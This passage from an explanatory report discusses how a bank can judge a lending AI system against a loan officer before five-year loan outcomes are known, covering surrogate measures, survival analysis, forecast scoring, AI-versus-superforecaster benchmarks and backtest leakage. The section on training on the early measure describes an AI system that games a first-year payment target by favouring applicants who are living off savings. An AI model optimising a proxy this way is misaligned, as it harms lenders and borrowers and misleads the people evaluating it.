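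*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports the views of 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. Most thought that early and late effects rarely point in opposite directions. Microsoft researchers had reported in 2012 that they couldn't find any experiment in which a statistically significant result later became significant in the other direction. The experts also found it hard to improve on the simplest surrogate, the early value of the outcome itself. That surrogate gave an estimate nearly double the actual effect of the job-training programme, but it got the direction right, which is mostly what a platform needs to decide whether to launch something. Direction could also be enough for a bank choosing between a human and an AI system, unless the AI system is expensive and has to earn back its cost.

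The exceptions tend to involve quality. Facebook switched off some quality filters for a random group of users, and their activity was higher by most measures after a month, but after two years it was lower. In another experiment, Facebook sent people only relevant notifications, and the time they spent on the site fell at first but was above the control group's after a year. In both cases, the early results were better for the version that served users worse.

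Sigerson and colleagues caution that systematic public evidence on reversals is scarce. Platforms usually stop experiments that go badly, so the long experiments available for checking surrogates are mostly ones that started well. Those checks also often have too little statistical power to detect a failure, and "long term" on a platform usually means months. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that nothing replaces a well-run long-term experiment, because even someone who wants to use surrogates needs a few such experiments to validate them.

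### Training a system on the early measure

An AI system trained to produce a good early result is especially likely to break the link between that result and the final one. In past loan data, the two are linked because borrowers who made their early payments on time could usually afford the loan. A system that searches thousands of applications for predictors of early payment will also find applicants likely to make those payments for other reasons, and it gets the same reward for approving them.

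Suppose that 90% of on-time payers in the old records had steady incomes and 10% were living off savings. Later, 2.5% of the first group and 27.5% of the second defaulted, which averages to the earlier figure of 5%. A developer trains a system to avoid missed payments in the first year. An applicant with no job but enough savings for 18 months of payments is almost certain to pay for a year, so the system ranks that applicant near the top. If half of the system's 720 on-time payers are living off savings, 9 of the steady earners and 99 of the others will default. That is 108 defaults, or 15% of the on-time payers, which is how the AI system in the lending example came to have a true default rate of 22%.

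An officer can make the same mistake if the bank pays bonuses for clean first-year records. But an officer told to find good borrowers will probably ask what happens when an applicant's savings run out. The machine won't account for this unless it has been trained to, and the better it is at optimising the early measure, the more applicants it will find whose savings will run out later.

Sigerson and colleagues describe a similar problem on platforms, which one of their experts called "metric gaming". In past experiments, people who were active after seven days were also more active after 60. A team that sends every user a notification on the seventh day can raise seven-day activity without changing activity at 60 days. Something similar may have happened in *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), a study of how to choose customers for an intervention. After the first month, the surrogate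 index estimated the effect on 18-month revenue about as well as the actual revenue did. But rules trained directly to maximise revenue over the first one to six months did not detectably beat the company's existing practice.

The safest training target is the full five-year outcome of old loans, despite the gaps that selective labels leave. If the developer has to use early measures, the bank should judge the system on different ones. In the example, checking whether each borrower's savings were falling would have been enough. After one year, applying the 2.5% and 27.5% rates to the two kinds of on-time payer predicts the full total of 108 defaults. But the bank has to think of checking savings before it knows that they matter, and a system trained on the new index could eventually find a weakness in that index too.

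### When some of the outcomes are in

A bank that makes loans every year gets its results gradually. After three years, some of its loans are three years old and others are only one. Survival analysis uses the data from each loan for as long as the bank has observed it.

Suppose the bank makes 400 loans at the start of each year to applicants whom only the AI system approves. At the end of the third year, it counts defaults by the age of the loan:

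| Year of the loan | Loans still running at the start | Defaults during the year | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1,200 | 60 | 5% |
| Second | 760 | 38 | 5% |
| Third | 361 | 18 | 5% |

Dividing all 116 defaults by 1,200 loans gives 9.7%, which is too low because most of the loans are young. The Kaplan–Meier method, named after two statisticians, multiplies the chances of getting through each year instead. If n is the number of loans still running at the start of a year and d is the number that default during it,

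chance of lasting three years = (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × (1 − d₃/n₃)

In this example, 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 86%, of loans last three years without defaulting, so roughly 14% default in that time. The data don't cover years four and five. If 7% of the bank's older loans that lasted three years defaulted in the next two, the five-year default rate would be about 20%. Applying that 7% to the newer loans is a surrogate assumption like the earlier ones, but it covers only the last part of the risk, and the bank relies on it less each year. The loans near the lending limit in the car-lending trial showed that waiting can matter a great deal.

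The method assumes that newer loans will behave like older ones of the same age. If the developer updated the AI system after the first year, the third-year default rate comes entirely from loans that the old version chose. As in a trial, early repayment is a known outcome. If the bank treats a loan repaid early as one it lost track of, the calculation counts the borrower as still able to default, which makes the default rate too high.

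#### Correcting the predictions with finished loans

Once some loans have run for the full five years, the bank can use them to check its predictions for the rest. Chen compared the surrogate index with a method that does this, called prediction-powered inference. It estimates the difference between two deciders as

difference in finished loans + λ × (predicted difference in all loans − predicted difference in finished loans)

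Suppose the AI system's default rate is 4 points lower than the officer's among finished loans. A model based on early payments predicts a gap of 5 points for those same loans and 6 points for all loans. With λ set to 1, the estimate is 4 + (6 − 5) = 5 points. If the model overestimates the gap by the same amount for finished loans as for all loans, the error cancels. With λ set to 0, the estimate uses only the actual outcomes of finished loans. The method sets λ according to how useful the predictions are.

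Chen tested both methods on real data, including an email marketing experiment with 64,000 customers. He hid most of the purchases and tried to estimate the effect of the emails from early signals such as website visits. The surrogate index was off by about 25%, and its 95% confidence intervals contained the true effect only 7.2% of the time. Comparing the two methods' estimates is meant to catch such failures, but this check detected the problem in only 11% of the trials. It did detect the problem in an experiment with 14 million users. A lender is much more likely to have thousands of loans than millions, so the check could miss a large error.

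In a sample of 30,000 where purchases were rare, the 95% intervals from prediction-powered inference contained the true value only 85% of the time. The method also requires the finished cases to be like a random sample of all cases, but finished loans are always the oldest. Chen recommends it as the main analysis when that condition holds and there are enough finished outcomes, with the surrogate index as a secondary check.

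With five-year loans, the bank has to wait for the correction because no loan reaches full term before year five. If the bank lends at a steady rate, only a sixth of its loans will have reached full term after six years. Until then, it has to estimate the link between early indicators and final outcomes from older loans, where Chen's guarantees for the correction don't automatically apply.

### Estimating a new rule's long-term results

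The methods so far compare groups after both deciders have acted. A bank may also want to know how a new decision rule would do before running it for long, and old records can help if the new rule's choices resemble past ones. Saito, Abdollahpouri and colleagues (2024), in *Long-term Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning*, add early results to the reweighting of past decisions. They split the expected long-term outcome into two parts. With x for the facts of the case, a for the action and s for the early result,

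expected outcome = g(x, s) + h(x, a, s)

The early result explains the first part, and the second part is whatever else depends on the action. Using the surrogate index means assuming that the second part is zero. Suppose a bank offers some loans with very low payments in the first year. A borrower who has paid on time on one of these loans is riskier than a borrower with the same record on an ordinary loan, and h represents this difference.

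To estimate the first part, Saito and colleagues give more weight to past cases whose early results would be more common under the new rule. If 30% of similar borrowers missed a payment under the old rule and 15% would under the new one, each past borrower who missed a payment counts as half a borrower, and each who paid counts as about 1.2. They estimate the second part with a model of past outcomes. The combined estimate is right on average if surrogacy holds, or if the model correctly captures how outcomes differ between actions among cases with the same early result.

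In simulations with 1,000 cases where surrogacy failed moderately, the method had a squared error 71% lower than an approach that assumed surrogacy. With 200 cases, its squared error was 36% lower than that of a standard method that ignored early results. Saito and colleagues then used data from a music streaming service, where about four million users each received recommendations from one of three systems. The new method had the smallest error for all three, and the next best method's squared error was 9% to 15% larger. But the early result was listening in the first week and the "long-term" result was listening in the third week, so the test is weak evidence about outcomes that take years.

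*Short-Long Policy Evaluation with Novel Actions* (2024) deals with actions missing from the old records, such as a type of loan the bank has never offered. The bank would use the new rule for a short time and combine the results with long histories from older rules. The paper presents two algorithms for settings where the reward at each moment depends only on the current state, and reports much more accurate estimates than earlier methods. For a lender, the state would be the borrower's finances at the time. If the bank records only whether payments are up to date, a steady earner and someone about to run out of savings are recorded as being in the same state, and the forecast for the new loan will have the same fault as the simple surrogate.

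Another approach learns from many earlier experiments instead of relying on one historical link between an early indicator and the final outcome. *Many Hands Make Light Work* (2026) proposes a method for this that can estimate long-term effects even without short-term surrogates. Large platforms run more than 10,000 experiments a year, so they can build up the collection of experiments this requires. A bank with one five-year trial has too little data, although banks that pooled their trials might eventually have enough.

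## Testing forecasts when decisions take too long to resolve

Each loan decision depends on a forecast of how likely the applicant is to default, and forecasts are easier to test than decisions. If the officer puts an applicant's risk at 5% and the AI system puts it at 18%, both approve the loan, so its outcome can't show which of them decides better. But it does give some evidence about which forecast was closer. In the lending example, the bank could compare forecasts on all 6,000 loans with known outcomes, instead of only the 1,000 that the AI system would have refused.

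The bank can also ask for forecasts of events that happen sooner, such as whether an applicant will miss a payment within six months or lose their job within a year. It can check some of these forecasts even for people it refused, because a credit bureau may record whether they fell behind on other debts. Scoring the forecasts tests the estimate of risk, which was all that the officer and the AI system disagreed about in the case of the self-employed builder. It doesn't test the rest of the decision, which depends on the available options and the loss ratio.

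### Scoring a probability

The most common score for such forecasts is the Brier score. Let p be the probability someone gives to an event, and let y be 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, define the score as

(p − y)²

A perfect forecast scores 0, and lower scores are better. The officer gave the builder a 25% chance of default and the AI system gave him 15%, so their scores would be:

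| | Officer (25%) | AI system (15%) |
|---|---|---|
| Builder repays | 0.0625 | 0.0225 |
| Builder defaults | 0.5625 | 0.7225 |

If the bank lent to 100 applicants like him and 16 defaulted, the officer's average score would be 0.1425 and the AI system's would be 0.1345, which is better. With 20 defaults their scores would be equal, and with more than 20 the officer's would be better. If the true chance of default is 15%, the bank needs about 400 independent loans of this kind for an 80% chance of detecting the AI system's advantage.

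The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that forecasters get the best expected score by stating what they believe. Someone who thinks the chance is q but states p has an expected score of

(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The second part is the same whatever the forecaster states, and the first part is zero only when p equals q. The logarithmic score is also proper, and it penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily. Counting how often a forecast falls on the correct side of 50% is not proper, because a forecaster who believes the chance is 20% would get the same credit for stating 1% or 49%. Paleka and colleagues advise against using this kind of accuracy as the main measure.

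Brier scores are comparable only when the forecasters answer the same questions. Someone who correctly gives every applicant a 5% chance of default has an expected score of 0.0475, while someone who correctly gives a riskier group 20% has an expected score of 0.16. A decision-maker who approves only safe applicants would therefore get a lower, and so better, score without being a better forecaster.

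An average score can also hide skill at predicting rare events. Paleka and colleagues imagine 50 questions that are like coin tosses and 50 about events with a 5% chance. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but knows nothing about the coin tosses scores about 0.125 overall, where lower is better. Another who has no special knowledge of the rare events but scores 0.15 instead of 0.25 on the coin tosses gets about 0.10 overall. A bank that worries mainly about rare, expensive frauds would probably prefer the first forecaster, despite the worse score.

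### Calibration and telling cases apart

A forecaster is well calibrated if events given a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. Paleka and colleagues show why calibration isn't enough with an example of 100 cardinals, one of whom will become pope. A forecaster who gives each cardinal a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated. A second forecaster gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual winner, and about 0.5% to everyone else. The second forecaster looks badly calibrated, because one in five of the front-runners won instead of one in ten, but their forecasts are clearly more useful and have a better Brier score (0.0085 against 0.0099).

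The same thing matters for loans. Suppose that half of 1,000 borrowers have a 4% chance of default, the other half have a 16% chance, and the actual defaults match. Three forecasters score as follows:

| Forecast for the safer half | Forecast for the riskier half | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.0900 |
| 4% | 16% | 0.0864 |
| 10% | 30% | 0.0980 |

The forecaster who said 10% and 30% has the worst score but can tell the two halves apart. Once the bank has seen enough results, it can correct the numbers by reading 10% as 4% and 30% as 16%. It can't do anything similar for the forecaster who gave everyone 10%. If b is the overall default rate, the average score splits into

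b(1 − b) + calibration error − separation

For the forecaster in the last row, this is 0.0900 + 0.0116 − 0.0036 = 0.0980. The separation term measures how much default rates differ between the groups the forecaster distinguishes.

A comparison of AI and human forecasts is fair only if both sets are recalibrated or neither is. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of claims that AI matches human forecasters, describes a test on 177 past questions in which a language model scored 0.0934 and a human crowd scored 0.0952 (lower is better). The model won only because the researchers had recalibrated its forecasts and not the crowd's. Without recalibration, the model scored 0.0999.

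### How AI systems compare with skilled forecasters

Most tests of AI forecasting use questions about politics, economics and sport that can be answered within weeks or months. They often compare AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in earlier forecasting tournaments. AI systems were clearly behind superforecasters in 2025 and have since nearly or completely caught up.

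#### ForecastBench

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a continuing test that uses two kinds of question. Dataset questions come from templates applied to regularly updated figures, such as share prices, economic statistics and counts of armed conflicts. Market questions come from forecasting platforms and prediction markets, where people bet on events. These questions more often need judgment about something that hasn't happened before.

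In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The best was a Cassi AI ensemble that searches for recent information and combines the forecasts of several models. It was also the first named system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions. On a preliminary ranking that uses only dataset questions, 17 entries were ahead of the superforecasters.

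The overall margins are small. ForecastBench converts Brier scores to a scale on which always forecasting 50% earns 50% and perfect forecasts earn 100%. In *AI reaches human superforecaster range*, Lightning Rod, a company competing in the contest, reports that the superforecasters scored 69.3% in early July and its own fourth-placed model scored 67.7%.

This comparison has weaker data on humans than on AI systems. The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so the humans and today's AI systems have answered different questions, and comparing their scores requires a statistical adjustment for difficulty. The institute says its results fit parity better than an AI lead, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. According to *The copier line*, an analysis of the published data, the humans' score rests on 521 resolved dataset questions and only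 57 resolved market questions, with the two sets weighted equally. Luck can have a large effect on results from so few market questions. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Human Superforecasters* (2025) cites an estimate that a noticeably noisier forecaster would still beat a perfect one 24% of the time over 50 questions.

Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in doubting the result, but some of its objections are sound. Its *Not So Fast* points out that some market questions are really dataset questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. The company's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* adds that new AI systems enter every two weeks, so one will eventually beat the human score by chance.

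The company also asks whether the top systems are forecasting or just collecting other people's forecasts. A system that can look up the betting odds on a question can match the crowd by copying them. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), an unreviewed preprint from a little-known firm, claims that across 25 rounds of ForecastBench the models' forecasts added almost no information to the market price. If so, this matters a lot to a bank, because there are no betting odds on whether a builder will repay his loan.

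#### Metaculus tournaments

Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs a more direct comparison in which humans and bots answer the same questions over the same months. It hides its professional forecasters' answers from the bots. 173 bots forecast 297 questions that resolved between January and May 2026, and ten professionals answered 99 of them. Metaculus then combined the professionals into one team and the ten best bots into another.

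| Season | Bot team's average score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

A score of zero would mean the teams did equally well. The scores are logarithmic, so on a yes-or-no question, −20 means roughly that the bots gave the actual result a 49% probability when the professionals gave it 60%. With the professionals still at 60%, a score of −1.25 would mean the bots gave it about 59%.

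The spring gap between the bots and the professionals could easily have been chance, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the summer gap was even less clear. In spring, the bots did better than the professionals on questions with numerical answers and worse on yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions, but there were only 21 continuous numerical questions and nine multiple-choice ones.

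A bank would probably use one system rather than the ten best, so team scores overstate how well its system is likely to forecast. In the spring individual rankings, nine of the ten professionals finished above every bot. In the summer rankings, professionals still took the top four places, but bots took four of the top ten. Loan officers aren't professional forecasters, so a system that forecasts slightly worse than these professionals could still do better than most officers on similar questions.

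In September 2026, an AI system won a seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that AI systems also came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. One person had built the winner in under 150 hours. The questions covered about four months and included the price of oil and the spread of a hantavirus outbreak. The human entrants weren't necessarily the world's best forecasters. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines*, by a forecaster who works with one of the competing AI companies, calls such tournaments closer to exhibitions than to strict head-to-head tests.

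Betting against a market shows whether a system forecasts better than the crowd, since copying the market price earns nothing. Hindustan Times reports that one AI forecasting company had made 6% since June on a $100,000 account, and that a developer at another company turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months. The developer's return was the sixth-best in the market's history, so luck may account for much of it.

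### Backtests and leaked answers

Even four months is a long wait for a developer comparing this week's version of a system with last week's. Developers therefore rely on backtests, which use questions whose answers are already known, but Paleka and colleagues found that those answers can leak to the system in several ways.

#### Questions that give themselves away

Suppose someone asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to be 100. A tester could use the question in 2025 because her death had settled it. But she would not have turned 100 until 2026, so a yes could not have been confirmed by 2025, and a forecaster who knows the test date can deduce that the answer is no. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one well-known set had resolved early in this way, and that at least 10% in another set were trivial for the same reason.

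Suppose a bank tests a system on five-year loans made three years ago and keeps only those with a final result. Every loan in the test will have either defaulted or been paid off early. The test leaves out borrowers who are still paying, who are probably the majority. Paleka and colleagues recommend using only questions whose answer could be confirmed by now, whatever it turned out to be. For five-year loans, that means loans made at least five years ago.

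Questions written after the event cause a related problem. Journalists report what happened more often than what didn't, so a question based on a news story tends to have the answer yes. Some questions are also so specific that nobody would ask them in advance. One set included a question about whether a body would be found in a bin on a particular block of a Detroit street. On yes-or-no questions from that set, even weak classifiers were right more than 80% of the time.

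#### Search engines that know the future

An AI forecaster usually needs to search for information, and a backtest has to limit it to pages that existed at the time. Search engines are bad at filtering by date. Paleka and colleagues found a page supposedly from January 2024 that mentioned a Nobel Peace Prize announced that October. Even a correctly dated page can hint at later events, because today's search engine selected it. When they searched for "wuhan" and allowed only pages from before December 2018, the results featured the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which became famous during the COVID-19 pandemic.

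Filtering out pages that obviously reveal the answer helps, but it won't catch subtler hints. Searching a stored copy of old pages with an old or very simple search method is safer, though it may miss useful information and so make the system look worse than it is.

#### Training that runs past the date of the question

A language model asked to forecast a past event may have learned the outcome in training. Developers publish a cut-off date for a model's knowledge, but Paleka and colleagues warn that the model may have information from after that date. They asked a version of GPT-4o with a stated cut-off of October 2023 about a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that year, and its first answer was that it had no information. When they told it that its cut-off was November 2023, it gave the correct date in November. They allow that this could have been a guess, because newspapers in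 October had discussed a possible visit. A model's release date is a safer limit than its stated cut-off, as long as the developer hasn't since added newer facts to the model's instructions.

A model can still benefit from hindsight after names are removed from loan files. A model trained in 2026 has never seen the builder's file, but it may know that interest rates rose sharply in 2022 and which industries suffered. If the bank asks it about loans made in 2021, it can mark down the applicants most exposed to those changes, using knowledge the loan officer didn't have in 2021.

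A model that doesn't know any outcomes can still have a smaller version of this advantage. FutureSearch, a forecasting company that audited its own backtest, found no sign that Claude Opus 5 knew the answers. But it couldn't rule out that the model searched more effectively because its training had ended closer to the test period. The models tested had training cut-offs up to 11 months apart, so newer ones may have looked better partly for this reason.

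#### Betting everything on one event

Backtests can also reward gambling, as can live contests. Suppose 100 questions all depend on an election that either side is equally likely to win. Each question has a 90% chance of resolving yes if one side wins and a 10% chance if the other does. An honest forecaster says 50% every time and scores 0.25, where lower is better. A gambler assumes the first side will win and says 90% every time, for an expected score of 0.09 if that side wins and 0.73 if it loses. The gambler beats every honest forecaster half the time, despite a much worse average score of 0.41.

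A system that assumes there will be no recession could top a ranking of lending forecasts in the same way. Paleka and colleagues suggest testing forecasters over several separate periods so that no single event decides the ranking.

### From months to years

People who forecast short-term events well also have some advantage in forecasting longer-term ones. According to Hindustan Times, a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues found that superforecasters could distinguish events that would happen from those that wouldn't as reliably 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. But 300 days is much less than five years.

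Tetlock and colleagues (2023) analyzed a rare set of forecasts that experts made in 1988 and 1997 for five, ten and 25 years ahead. The researchers had chosen slow-changing topics to give the forecasters a reasonable chance. Specialists were better than generalists at forecasting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at forecasting changes to national borders. Accuracy also fell faster as the forecast period lengthened on topics where expertise had given no advantage at shorter range.

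These results suggest that a short test can help predict accuracy on longer forecasts about the same topic, but that skill on one topic may not carry over to another. They come from human experts forecasting slow-moving politics, where assuming little change is often a good start. They may not hold for AI systems, or for subjects like a borrower's finances, which can change much faster than borders do.

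No comparable evidence exists for AI forecasters, because good ones are too new. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI company Mantic, told Hindustan Times that he thinks human judgment still has an edge when forecasting years ahead, but nobody has tested this rigorously. ForecastBench doesn't answer the question either. In early 2026, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* noted that only a fraction of the benchmark's questions had resolved, mostly those with the shortest horizons.

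Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* describes the ideal experiment as removing all knowledge of modern events from an AI system and asking it what came next. That would be a very long backtest, with all the leakage problems described above. The article also points out that top human and AI forecasters have repeatedly underestimated progress in AI itself. One explanation is that they start from how often things happened in the past, which works well until a trend breaks. Another is that progress in AI is one big event, so a single mistake affected many forecasts.

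A bank can measure how quickly a forecaster's advantage fades as the forecast period lengthens. Suppose an AI system and a loan officer both forecast missed payments, and the AI system's average Brier score is better by 0.010 at three months, 0.006 at six and 0.002 at twelve. The bank would then have little reason to expect an advantage at five years. A lead that held steady or grew over the first two years would be more encouraging, though a recession in year four could still reverse it.

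### Questions that nobody can settle in time

The bank can't learn the answers to some questions in time, and it can never learn others, such as whether a refused applicant would have repaid. Consistency checks don't need the answers, but they can't show whether a forecast of 15% or 25% is closer to the truth. Researchers have therefore tried to score forecasts against other forecasts.

#### Reciprocal scoring

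In reciprocal scoring, which Karger and colleagues proposed in 2021, forecasters predict what another group of skilled forecasters will say and earn more the closer they come. If they expect the other group to be careful and well informed, their best prediction should be close to their own best estimate of the truth.

Paying people to agree gives them a reason to withhold what only they know. Suppose an officer has heard that the builder is about to lose his main customer and thinks his chance of default is 40%. She expects the other group, who have only seen the file, to say 20%, so she earns more by saying 20% too. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, note that the simplest such schemes, which pay people for matching someone else's answer, elicit only what everybody knows.

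#### Markets that settle themselves

Srinivasan and colleagues designed a market to avoid this problem. It works as follows:

1. Forecasters arrive one at a time, see all the earlier forecasts and give their own.
2. After each forecast, the market closes with a small fixed probability, so nobody knows who will be last.
3. The last forecast takes the place of the outcome.
4. Earlier forecasters earn money if they moved the forecast closer to the last one, and lose money if they moved it away. The last few get a flat fee.

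If the previous forecast was q₀, yours is q and the last is r, your payment is proportional to

r × ln(q / q₀) + (1 − r) × ln((1 − q) / (1 − q₀))

Suppose the forecast for the builder stands at 20%. The officer who knows about his customer raises it to 30%, later forecasters add what they know, and the market closes at 35%. The officer earns 0.055 units. If later forecasters had ignored her and the market had closed at 20%, she would have lost 0.026 units.

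A forecaster who is scored against the last forecast has a reason to be honest because later forecasters can see her answer and add their own information. If enough of them follow her, that information outweighs any attempt to mislead the last forecaster, and the last forecast becomes a reasonable substitute for the truth. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honesty is her best strategy if everyone else reports honestly. Everyone could also agree to repeat the same number, but then nobody would improve the forecast and the scored forecasters would earn nothing.

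The proof requires forecasters to start from the same beliefs and reason perfectly, and it requires each forecaster's information to be independent of the others' given the truth. Those conditions are demanding, and Srinivasan and colleagues acknowledge that experiments with related methods have had mixed results.

There is little practical evidence that prediction markets work when bets are settled at the market's own final prices. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) describes a market on whether scientific studies would replicate. The replications took so long that the researchers settled the bets at the final prices, which later proved right in 75% of cases. But the traders had thought they were betting on the real results, so this accuracy doesn't show that a market would work if traders knew it would settle at its final prices.

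#### When everyone makes the same mistake

Neither method can detect an error that all the forecasters share. Suppose the builder's true chance of default is 30%, but all the forecasters have learned from the same old loans, which make it look like 20%. Under reciprocal scoring, both groups say 20% and earn full marks. In the self-settling market, someone who realises the mistake and says 30% loses money when the next forecaster moves the number back. Adding forecasters with the same experience would only make the wrong answer look more certain.

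AI forecasters may be especially prone to this. Several can be built on the same language model, and even different models have learned from much of the same text. If a bank scored its AI system by how closely it agreed with five others, the bank might mostly be measuring how similar the systems are.

The bank can reduce the risk by including some questions that will be answered within a year. It could ask about 200 applicants and tell the forecasters that it will score their forecasts for 50 of them against real events, without saying which 50. The forecasters would then have a reason to correct a mistake that everybody else was making, and the bank would find out whether forecasts that agreed were also accurate.

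### From a forecast to a choice

Even accurate forecasts can mislead a bank about the effect of its decisions. Suppose a bank sometimes lets borrowers in trouble skip a few payments, and wants to know whether this helps. It asks how likely a borrower is to default if the bank grants such a break, and how likely if it doesn't. The answers are 40% and 10%, and both may be accurate. But the bank gives breaks to people who have lost their jobs, and 50% of them might have defaulted without one, so the breaks may have helped them.

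Srinivasan and colleagues give a similar example, in which forecasts of mortality are higher with a health measure than without it. The measure works, but governments introduce it only when many people are already dying. In both cases, the forecast reflects why someone chose the option as well as what the option does. In symbols, with d for the option and Y(d) for the outcome it would lead to, the forecaster estimates

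P(Y = 1 | the bank chose d)

while the bank needs P(Y(d) = 1) for the borrower in front of it.

The earlier case of 2,000 applicants with similar files has the same problem. A good forecaster who knows how the officer works should say that such an applicant, if approved, has a 12% chance of defaulting. But if the bank handed the decision to an AI system that approved all 2,000, 18.5% would default, because the applicants the officer refused were riskier.

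One remedy is to decide some payment breaks by coin toss and score only the forecasts for those cases, where the two probabilities are the same. Another is to include more of the circumstances in each question, for example by asking how likely someone who lost their job last month is to default with and without a break. Astral Codex Ten points out that AI systems can answer far more such questions than people can. But it also reports that AI systems did significantly worse on "if" questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. The institute is now using a computer strategy game to study this, because researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what difference it makes.

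A forecaster can also score better on average and still cause worse choices. Suppose 800 applicants have a 5% chance of default and 200 have a 25% chance, and the bank lends to anyone whose forecast is below 20%.

| | Forecast for the 800 | Forecast for the 200 | Expected Brier score | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster A | 5% | 18% | 0.0765 | 550,000 |
| Forecaster B | 12% | 25% | 0.0794 | 600,000 |

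Forecaster A has the better score but puts the risky applicants just below the cut-off, so the bank lends to them and loses 250 on each. Forecaster B is badly wrong about the safe applicants, but the bank still approves them all and refuses the risky ones. A seven-point error has the same effect on the Brier score wherever it falls, but the bank loses money only if the error moves someone across the cut-off. The bank should therefore also calculate the profit from acting on each set of forecasts when it compares the officer's with the AI system's.

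## Deciding how much to delegate before the outcomes are in

A bank has to decide whether the loan officer or the AI system will handle next month's applications, even though any trial of five-year loans would take years to produce results. Leaving the officer in charge could also be a mistake. The bank can act on the evidence it has now, provided it keeps the records and comparison cases needed to judge later which one decides better.

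### What to record on the day

Some details are easy to store when the decision is made and impossible to recover five years later.

| What to record | Why the bank will need it |
|---|---|
| Both deciders' choices, each made before seeing the other's | To find the disagreement cases |
| Both deciders' estimates of the chance of default | To compare their forecasts on loans that both approve |
| The application as it stood, with notes on anything the officer learned in person | To review the reasoning fairly and test future systems on the same case |
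| The AI system's exact version, settings and instructions | To keep the results of different versions apart |
| Who made the final choice, and how likely a random draw was to give them the case | To weight the results correctly |

The bank should also fix the outcome, the horizon and the loss ratio before it sees any results. Someone who can choose afterwards among three outcomes and three horizons has nine chances to find a difference. If the nine tests were independent and the deciders equally good, at least one would be significant at the 5% level about 37% of the time. Real tests overlap, so the chance would be lower, but still well above 5%. In Dane County, someone who picked the loss ratio afterwards could have chosen between a result that favored the judge and no clear result.

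*MetaRoute-Bench* (2026), a paper on software that assigns tasks to different AI tools, similarly recommends setting the pass marks before testing. It also recommends reporting results separately for each kind of task, because an average can hide that a system helps with one kind and does harm with another. According to *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation*, reporting standards for medical trials of AI systems call for researchers to specify the inputs a system needs and how staff work with it, handle its errors and update it.

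### Turning doubtful evidence into a probability

Suppose the bank starts at even odds that the AI system is better on the disagreement cases. After a year, the borrowers it chose have missed fewer payments than the officer's. If missed payments are a valid surrogate for default, this result is eight times as likely from a better system as from a worse one. If they are not, the result says nothing either way. With v for the chance that the surrogate is valid, the simplest way to combine the two possibilities is

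likelihood ratio = 8 × v + 1 × (1 − v)

If v is 70%, the ratio is 5.9 and the probability that the AI system is better rises from 50% to 86% (5.9 / 6.9). If v is 30%, the ratio is 3.1 and the probability is 76%.

Now suppose that the officer's choices would lead to 200 defaults per 1,000 loans in these cases, as in the lending example. A better AI system would have 150 and a worse one 300, so delegating saves 50 defaults or adds 100. With p for the probability that the system is better, delegation pays when

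p × 50 > (1 − p) × 100

which means when p is above two thirds. Both 86% and 76% pass. At 86%, the bank can expect about 28 fewer defaults per 1,000 loans, worth about 140,000 at 5,000 each.

The simple formula hides an assumption that can reverse the answer. It treats a misleading indicator as no more likely to look this good than a valid one would be if the AI system were worse. Suppose a valid indicator looks this good 40% of the time for a better system and 5% of the time for a worse one. The probability that the system is better then depends on how often an invalid indicator looks this good:

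| How often an invalid indicator looks this good | 70% chance of validity | 30% chance of validity |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 86% | 76% |
| 20% | 78% | 63% |
| 40% | 72% | 58% |

The simple formula gives the top row. The bottom row is more realistic for a system trained to avoid missed payments, because it would probably have few of them whether or not its borrowers repaid in the end. Delegation is still worthwhile in every row at a 70% chance of validity, but only in the top row at 30%.

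A second indicator adds less than it seems to if it has the same weakness as the first. Borrowers who are living off savings will pay on time and stay out of overdraft, so a bank that multiplies the two pieces of evidence together partly counts the same thing twice.

### When a mistake could be very large or permanent

If a better system saves G and a worse one costs L, delegation pays when p, the probability that the system is better, is above L / (G + L). The bank stands to gain 250,000 per 1,000 loans or lose 500,000, so the threshold is 67%. Suppose a worse system would also be easy to fool, with a 10% chance of letting through a fraud that costs 20 million. That adds 2 million to the expected loss and raises the threshold to 91%, so the 86% is no longer enough.

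Even 91% is too low if a loss of 20 million would bankrupt the bank, because it would also lose its future profits. Instead of refusing to delegate, the bank could have an officer check the largest loans. If this cut the possible fraud to 2 million, the threshold would fall to 74% and delegation would be worthwhile again.

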